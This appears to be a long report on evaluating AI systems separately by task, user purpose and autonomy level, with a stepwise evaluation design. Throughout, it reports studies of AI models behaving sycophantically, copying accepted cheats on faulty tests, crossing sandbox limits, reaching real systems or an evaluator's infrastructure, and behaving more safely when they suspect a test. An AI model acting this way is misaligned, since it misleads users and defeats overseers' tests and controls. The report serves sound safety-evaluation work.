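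The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. A person who knew only the 9% figure would trust Claude too much when asking whether their partner was in the wrong.

The sample came from ordinary use of Claude in March and April 2026 and may have included several models. However, *FIGS* (2026), a test of eight models in longer conversations, found a similar pattern. On average, the models were sycophantic in 57% of scenarios about family and friends and 30% of those about science and technology. The ranking of subjects was consistent across models. The rate was almost the same for low-severity scenarios (46.5%) and high-severity ones (48.6%).

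Differences between school subjects are less certain. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found sycophancy rates for AI tutors of 17.5% in chemistry, 16.9% in economics and 10.4% in biology. But the AI judges that graded the tutors disagreed on 15.2% of the economics cases and 8.6% of the biology ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

### The user's views and distress

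Models also respond to what the user seems to think. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites studies in which some models matched the user's views, such as their politics, more than 90% of the time, and in which models switched from their initial answer to the user's answer 58.2% of the time overall. Whether a prompt says "I believe" or "They believe" can also affect the response. These percentages are hard to compare because researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours.

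Models are more sycophantic under pressure from users. In Anthropic's sample, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* likewise found that all three models it tested agreed with users' wrong opinions more often when users stated them over several rounds than when they stated them once.

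Anthropic suggests that pushback helps explain the high rate in conversations about relationships, where 21% of users pushed back, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. But if pushback had the same effect everywhere, this difference would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point, so most of the gap between 25% and 9% must have another cause. Anthropic also mentions the possibility that users give Claude only their side of the story.

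The evidence about distress is thinner, partly because comfort and flattery can look alike. In the study of AI tutors, judges disagreed most about replies that mixed empathy, hedging, partial agreement and correction. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 was kind without telling the user only what they wanted to hear. It said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

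### The length of a task

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's agents, for example, completed a smaller share of the longer tasks its researchers gave them than of the shorter ones. Limited capability probably caused many of these failures, but departures from instructions can accumulate in the same way. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of breaking its instructions with each action, independently of the others, it would break them at least once in about 1% of jobs with ten actions and 39% of jobs with 500.

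In practice, the actions probably aren't independent. Vaid had agents solve a second problem after the first, with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. If breaches cluster like this, fewer long jobs will contain a breach than if the actions were independent, but those that do will tend to contain more than one.

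Starting again with a fresh agent may limit the damage. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### The user's purpose

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Fable blocks tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses).

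Anthropic restricts Fable because an attacker and a company's security team might send exactly the same request, not because the model lacks ability. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests.

A hypothetical example shows why it makes sense to offer two forms of a model, one of them for vetted users. Suppose that of every 100 people who ask how to exploit a certain flaw, 98 are defenders who would each gain $500 from the answer and two are attackers who would each use it to do $100,000 of damage. Answering all 100 would do $49,000 of good and $200,000 of harm, so the model should refuse, even though refusing is the wrong response to 98 of them. If vetting reduces the attackers to one in 1,000, answering 1,000 requests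 would do $499,500 of good and $100,000 of harm, so the model should answer.

Developers can also reduce the harm each attacker can do. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only certain outputs, such as a patch for a vulnerability, and cannot steer the model themselves.

It is hard to measure how well such safeguards distinguish between users. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. This is an improvement if most of the avoided blocks would have been mistakes, but otherwise it is dangerous. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks alone is not enough to establish this.

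### Autonomy

An AI agent with internet access can do harm directly, while a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

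That is 21% of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. The result is alarming, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour was due to the model's freedom to act, because there was no matching set of runs in which the model had less access.

In another test, a mistake in the setup made the task impossible. UK AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. It did no damage. As in Vaid's experiments, the model had no honest way to succeed.

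Four other incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their task was to attack a simulated system, so these cases were alignment failures only to the extent that the models had reason to think the systems were real.

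Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. Most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the models had little opportunity to do this kind of harm. Four in 481 million is therefore not a sound estimate of the risk.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, to test whether models would still respect its limits. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 crossed those limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5.

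### Other agents

Vaid's main experiments tested whether agents cheat more after seeing others do it. Of the agents that worked alone, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions. The record automatically labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

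Seeing a cheat does not explain the whole rise from 7% to 94%. The teams were also told that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, and this statement alone led 30 of 68 single agents (44%) to cheat. Some problems may also have been easier to cheat on, which would have led more agents to cheat and left more cheats for others to see.

A later experiment controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

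| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

This is much better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. But the effect is not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research where an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so one good result may not carry over to a different model or setting.

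Seeing an accepted cheat could lead other agents to cheat by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it, and there is evidence for both. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, although the code shown was the same. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Leaving a rejected cheat in the record may therefore be risky, because it still shows agents the method.

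Warnings helped most when they came early. When the record did not label the cheat, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also placed single cheaters in networks of 256 agents. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But the spread depended heavily on the task, and on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

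Similar behaviour has occurred outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the false proofs and reused the trick.

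In another incident, agents used a message board to share ways to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that read it may therefore have been unusually likely to cheat even without it. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing what agents saw.

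### Where older automation is a good guide

Like older automation, AI systems can be more reliable in some conditions than in others. The simulated drone that was less accurate in bad weather is a reasonable model for a chatbot that is frank about science but flattering about relationships. In both cases, people can learn when to rely on the system and when to check for themselves. A shared record that shows a cheat being accepted is more like the Royal Majesty's broken antenna cable, because the person relying on the agent may see no sign that anything has changed.

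Purpose is one of the bases of trust in automation, so the older research also helps when people use a system for something its designers didn't intend. Anthropic says that it did not design Claude to provide medical guidance, but health and wellness made up 27% of the requests for personal guidance in its sample. As with the X-ray program, a good record elsewhere is weak evidence that Claude is reliable for this use. Some of these users told Claude that they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and relying on it may still be appropriate for them if they would otherwise have to guess.

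### Systems that respond to being tested

An ordinary autopilot behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Some older technology is an exception, such as the diesel cars that Volkswagen programmed to reduce their emissions during official tests, but engineers had to build that behaviour in. AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Researchers call a model's awareness that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". They detect it by reading the model's written reasoning or examining its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge linked signs of this awareness to a particular choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether those choices made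 the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Earlier work suggests that models look safer than they are when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it had the opposite effect. Apollo Research (2026), the testing organisation where Hobbhahn works, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use.

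This could matter a great deal for the sandbox result. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 80% of the scenarios and always respected the limits in those. All of its violations would then have come from the other 20%, so its violation rate when it didn't suspect a test would be 3.1% / 0.20 = 15.5%. If it had suspected a test in 92% of the scenarios, that rate would be 39%, the same as the overall rate for Mythos 5. The actual rate could be much lower, since a model may note that it could be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. We can't tell which of these is true from the 3.1% alone.

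A suspicion of being tested might make a model more careful in an audit of its behaviour but less careful in a hacking exercise. A model that treats every system it meets as part of an exercise may be more willing to attack a real one, as the four incidents with the faulty configuration suggest.

### Whose intention counts

An autopilot holds the same course for a captain and a hijacker, and nobody would call it misaligned for that. Developers expect an AI system to treat such users differently, even though it may have only the text of the request to judge by. An evaluator therefore learns little from a refusal rate without knowing who made the requests and why.

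The user and the developer can also want different things when neither intends harm. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude that found rare cases where the model undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected at first rated these conversations positively, but Anthropic wants Claude to protect users' long-term wellbeing, even if that means disagreeing with them.

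When the two intentions conflict, no reply can fully match both, so an evaluator has to say whose intention the score represents. The user's own wishes may also conflict, since someone who enjoys being told they are right may later regret following the advice.

### Behaviour that changes with updates

Manufacturers of older automation also issued new versions, but developers can now replace an AI model within weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. People who had learned which tasks they could rely on Mythos 5.1 for then had to find out how much of what they had learned still applied.

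Updates can make a model much less sycophantic. In conversations about relationships where earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on invented examples of users pushing back, although other changes between the two models may have contributed.

An update can improve one kind of behaviour and make another harder to judge. Mythos 5.2, for example, crossed fewer sandbox limits but showed more signs of test awareness. Developers can also revise their assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

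Users may not know which model they are relying on. When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Someone who asks Fable about both website design and network attacks may therefore be judging two models as if they were one.

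## Designing an evaluation by task, user and level of autonomy

Suppose an AI system behaves in unwanted ways in 1% of its conversations. It could be equally reliable in everything people use it for, or it could look like this invented system:

| Use | Unwanted behaviour | Share of conversations | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 0.2% | 90% | 81% |
| Explaining contracts | 2% | 9% | 9% |
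| Judging the user's side in a quarrel | 64% | 1% | 10% |
| Average over all conversations | | 1.0% | 6.7% |

People who ask about a quarrel get a bad answer nearly two times out of three, but nobody could guess that from the average rate of 1% across all conversations. When quarrels grow from 1% of conversations to 10%, the average rises to 6.7%, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who watched only the average might spend weeks looking for a fault in the latest update. The average could also fall for a bad reason, such as people with quarrels giving up on the system.

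Evaluating each use on its own avoids these mistakes. The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately, so it is an inference that they will work together.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. List the intended and foreseeable uses | Common practice, but judging whether the list is long enough is guesswork |
| 2. Cross task, user's purpose and level of autonomy | Inferred from evidence that behaviour varies with each |
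| 3. Measure the system in each combination | Tested practice and standard statistics |
| 4. Measure people working with the system | Tested practice, mostly with paid volunteers on short tasks |
| 5. Introduce failures and time the recovery | Tested in simulators of older automation, inferred for AI agents |
| 6. Set the permitted level of autonomy | Mostly inferred |
| 7. Repeat after updates or changes in use | Partly tested for updates, inferred for changes in use |

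### Step 1: list the uses

The list of tasks should include foreseeable uses of a system, such as asking Claude for medical guidance, as well as those its developers intended. Records of past use are the best place to start, followed by people who know the work. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that clinicians, teachers and lawyers are often well placed to see how AI affects people, but may lack the technical skill to build a test. A developer could ask them to describe the situations that worry them and have others do the programming.

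No list of uses will include every future one. One safeguard is to give the system little autonomy in any use that nobody has evaluated, for example by letting it make suggestions but not act. Another is to keep looking for failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to search users' responses for signs of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. This can catch only failures that users react to, so it would miss a flattering answer that simply pleased the user.

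### Step 2: cross task, purpose and autonomy

Suppose the company with the coding agent lists three tasks: repairing tests, changing the payment system and looking for security weaknesses. Its engineers want either to get the work done or to learn how to do it. The company is considering two levels of autonomy. The agent could wait for approval before each change, or make the change and report afterwards. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or cells.

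The company can test the same agent at both levels of autonomy. Users' purposes are harder to separate, because a trainee may send the same request as an engineer in a hurry. The evaluator can still assess how the same response affects each of them.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, did something similar with health and financial advice, but varied how vulnerable the user was rather than what the user wanted. They asked three AI models questions that contained nothing about the person asking. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, either for a generic user or for a user whose profile it could read. The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") for a generic user but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, such as people with heavy debts, poor health and little support.

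Kempermann and colleagues then included up to five facts about the user in the question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores from a judge who knew nothing about those users. So an evaluator can't assume that users will close the gap by explaining their situation.

No human experts checked these ratings, and a model may lower its score simply because the user is described as vulnerable. The study is therefore stronger evidence that ratings depend on information about the user than that the advice would have caused harm.

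The company can act on the evaluation's findings about users' purposes only through something it can observe. For example, it could give trainees accounts that offer hints by default, or restrict the security tools to staff it has vetted.

### Step 3: measure the system in each cell

If an evaluator runs 300 trials in a cell and sees no unwanted behaviour, the true rate may still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, all 300 trials would be clean about 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of clean trials.

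To support that claim about each of twelve cells, the evaluator needs 3,600 clean trials, and each claim still has its own chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all twelve rates are below 1%, the evaluator would need about 550 clean trials per cell, or roughly 6,600 in total.

With more tasks and more kinds of user, the number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. Kempermann and colleagues say that testing vast numbers of combinations may be impossible, and suggest starting with highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. The company could likewise run 600 trials in each of its four payment cells, enough to show a rate below 0.5%, and 60 in each of the other eight, enough for a rate below 5%. That takes 2,880 trials, fewer than before, and gives more assurance where a mistake would do the most harm.

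The trials have to vary as real requests do. Running one request 300 times shows only how the system handles that request.

A limit of 1% may also be far too loose for a popular system, since 1% of 10,000 daily jobs is 100 failures a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to learn more from a small test. The method estimates the probability *p* that each request will produce harmful instructions, rather than recording whether it did, because a model that nearly always refuses a request might still answer it one time in a thousand.

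They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), and used the ten highest scores. In theory, the highest expected score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so extending the line predicts the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

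A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 0.1% would count as accurate if the true figure were 0.01% or 1%. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, so it cannot predict what will happen when people find a new use for the system.

Models that recognise tests pose a different problem, because more trials of the same kind do not help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes one remedy, which is to take past conversations between users and an older model and have the new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in these replays as it later did in real use, while its rate on traditional tests did not match real use.

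Replays cannot show how the user would have responded to the new reply, and they contain few of the rare, dangerous requests that traditional tests are designed to include. They also require a store of real conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether outside evaluators could use public conversations instead.

### Step 4: measure people working with the system

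Suppose 2% of the agent's payment changes are faulty. If engineers catch 70% of the faulty ones, 0.6% of all changes are faulty and get through. If they catch only 20%, perhaps because the agent sends them too many changes to read, 1.6% get through. With a better agent that has a fault rate of 1%, these hurried engineers would let through 0.8%, which is still more than the 0.6% that careful engineers let through with the worse agent. Tests of the agents alone would favour the arrangement that lets more faulty changes through.

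This calculation assumes that the faults are equally easy to catch. Rewritten tests may be harder to spot than ordinary bugs, so the evaluation should give the engineers some of both.

Experiments with people can give very different results from tests without them. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested two models on 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of AI models. They then paid people to answer the same questions by chatting with one of the models. When the models had to reply with a single letter, the method behind many published scores, their scores differed from the accuracy of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could answer in their own words.

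GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b when each model answered alone, in its own words. When people used the models, the gap was only 9 points if they went straight to the AI and 5 points if they tried the question themselves first. People worded the questions more ambiguously than the test did, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. Both models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

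Many evaluators save money by having an AI model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and, when the agent made a mistake, quietly tried something else instead of objecting, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the service too highly.

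Simulated users may represent some people worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran similar shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the model that simulated the user also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users are still an inexpensive way to find obvious failures, but a company shouldn't rely on them to decide how much autonomy is safe.

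The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used real people in a pilot of its own. According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people who tried to make them fail (red teaming), and with people who used them for ordinary purposes (field testing). NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three of them, where 10 is the worst:

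| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing one application with another, but the differences within each row are informative. The meal planner looked riskiest with fixed prompts and least risky in ordinary use, while the other two looked safest with fixed prompts. The meal planner had only eight fixed prompts, including a request for hamburgers as raw as possible. Ordinary users may seldom ask for that, so both scores could be accurate for the requests they cover.

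People in a short experiment may also supervise a system differently from people who use it every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

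Newcomers seem to supervise mainly by approving each step, and experienced users by stepping in when something looks wrong, although the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. An experiment with newcomers would therefore be weak evidence of how well experienced engineers catch faults. Trust also changes with experience. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, conclude from earlier research that people tend to trust automation highly at first and much less once they see it make an error.

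The company should therefore study its own engineers doing their usual work over several weeks. It can't do this in every cell, since 300 trials with people cost far more than 300 automated ones. It makes sense to choose the cells where the agent sometimes fails, the harm would be serious, and the company is counting on an engineer to prevent it.

### Step 5: introduce failures and time the recovery

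The engineers will miss some failures, so the evaluator also needs to know how quickly they can recover from them. Researchers have long tested this by making automation fail in simulators, as Griffiths and colleagues did for air traffic control. Applying the method to AI agents is a modest inference.

Some research software already lets experimenters control how well automation works. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes a program with the same kinds of monitoring, joystick tracking and fuel tasks as the early Navy experiments, plus a radio-setting task. Researchers can set the automation's reliability separately for each task, from 0 to 100, and change it during a session. They could make the automation highly reliable for fuel but unreliable for tracking, then see whether people rely on it more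 for fuel and notice when it gets worse.

The program would need changes to imitate an AI agent. On the monitoring and radio tasks, lower reliability makes the automation slower but never wrong. If people have 10 seconds to respond to a warning light and the reliability is 75, the automation responds correctly after 2.5 seconds. An AI agent can fail by quickly giving a wrong answer that looks right. The paper introduces the program but does not report how quickly people recover.

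The company could test the coding agent on a copy of its payment system with invented customers. During the test, the agent releases a change that double-charges five customers a minute. The evaluator records how long the engineer takes to notice the problem, find the cause and stop the charges. Suppose this takes 12 minutes for engineers who approved each change and 40 minutes for those who let the agent work alone. The same fault would then affect 60 customers at the lower level of autonomy and 200 at the higher one.

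The failures should be rare and come without warning, because people who expect one every ten minutes will stay unusually alert. Some of the failures should be rewritten tests, which don't cause a crash and so may take the engineer much longer to notice.

### Step 6: set the permitted level for each cell

The company should set its limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the agent happens to meet. Suppose it allows at most 1% of the payment changes that go live to be faulty. The agent can't make these changes alone, because 2% of them would be faulty. Requiring engineers to approve the changes would reduce this to an acceptable 0.6% if they catch 70% of the faults, but only to 1.6% if they catch 20%. The company therefore has to take the engineers' workload into account, as well as the agent, when it sets the permission. It might allow the agent to submit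 ten payment changes a day for approval, but not a hundred.

The 70% estimate is uncertain. If engineers caught 28 of 40 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%, so they would miss faults in between 0.4% and 0.9% of all changes, which is within the limit. If they caught 7 of 10, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, and they could miss faults in up to 1.2% of changes, so the company would need to plant more faults before giving permission.

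Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that would govern how autonomously an agent may behave. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels of autonomy and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But one level for the whole agent would be too strict for test repairs or too lenient for payments, so it would be better to grant permission separately for each combination of task, user and level of autonomy.

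Designers may also be able to rule out some levels of autonomy before building the system. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, treat a person and an automated system as players in a game. Software first builds a simple model of the person from a simulation of human thinking. It then searches for a strategy that lets the automation keep the situation safe whatever the modelled person does. If none exists, the designers change which actions the automation may take or improve the model.

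Hajnorouzi and colleagues have tried this on a simplified driving example, but they did not repeatedly improve the model. The guarantee covers only the behaviour in the model, so a real driver who does something else could still crash. This kind of analysis can therefore reject a dangerous design but cannot replace tests with people.

### Step 7: repeat after updates or changes in use

A new model can behave differently for any combination of task, user and level of autonomy, but rerunning thousands of trials after every update may be impractical. Replayed conversations can help the company decide which combinations to retest first. OpenAI's researchers used them to predict how common various kinds of misbehaviour would be after a new model's release. When a rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, they had predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54%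 for predictions from deliberately difficult prompts.

Replays were less useful for rates that changed little. When rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, replays gave a better estimate in only three of nine categories than assuming the old rate, as one would expect when the old rate is already close. A company could use replays to find the cells where behaviour seems to have changed a lot, and rerun the full trials there first.

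A change in how people use a system may need no new trials. A developer who knew the three rates in the table of letters, contracts and quarrels could have calculated the rise to 6.7% from each use's new share. This only works if people keep asking the same kinds of question within each use. If the quarrels become more serious as well as more common, the 64% figure will be out of date.

Changes like this are likely for AI agents. Anthropic found that software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions through its public interface, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. If agents spread in medicine or finance, cells that now hardly affect the average could dominate it. The company should also repeat its measurements of people when engineers take on more approvals or have gone months without seeing a failure, even if the agent has not changed.

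### The case for a single score

Twelve results per system are hard to use. A hospital choosing between eight systems would have 96 numbers to compare, and could probably find some to justify whichever system it already preferred. A single score is simpler. It lets buyers compare systems, as long as every developer runs the same test, and lets a regulator set a minimum. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) describes this tension: academic tests often favour results that others can compare and reproduce, while people who deploy AI increasingly need evidence about long interactions.

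An average is also more precise than the result for a single cell. If 1% of 3,600 trials fail, the average failure rate is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. But if 3 of the 300 trials in one cell fail, the true rate for that cell could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.9%.

Sometimes a rough comparison is enough. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the model that did better alone also did better on average with people, though by a much smaller margin. A buyer choosing between the two would have chosen correctly from the test of the models alone, but might have paid too much for the difference.

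A composite score is misleading when someone needs a particular strength. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of how closely simulated users resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.1 had similar overall scores (74.7 and 73.5), but Gemini was closer to people in how it gave information (88.9 to 77.4), and GPT-5.1 was closer in how it reacted to the agent's errors (88.1 to 76.9). An evaluator studying how customers respond to mistakes should prefer GPT-5.1, despite its lower overall score. Zhou and colleagues therefore call their index "a summary, not a substitute for its components" and publish the separate measures too.

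A single score can be the worst result instead of an average. In NIST's three examples, the overall score is the worst of three results, so the meal planner scores 6.30 despite doing well in field testing. Scored this way, the system that handles letters, contracts and quarrels would get 64% from the start, and the growth in quarrels would not change its score.

The worst result is partly bad luck. If all twelve cells had a true failure rate of 2%, the worst would typically show about 3.3% in 300 trials. The worst result also doesn't account for how much harm each failure does, so clumsy wording in letters could count for more than charging a customer twice.

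A better minimum standard would set a limit for each cell according to the possible harm, and pass a system only if it met every limit. The buyer would still get a single answer, but excellent letters could not offset dangerous payment changes. The limits would have to differ between buyers. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that NIST plans to let agencies and industries adjust ARIA's scores to the risks they are willing to accept, and that NIST does not offer the programme as a certification.

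The plain average is still the right figure for estimating totals. If 1% of conversations go wrong, a company that expects a million next month, with the same mix of uses, should prepare for about 10,000 failures. An average can also show whether an update improved the model, provided the developer keeps the mix fixed. With the original shares of letters, contracts and quarrels, the system would still have scored 1% a year later, so nobody would have looked for a fault in the update.
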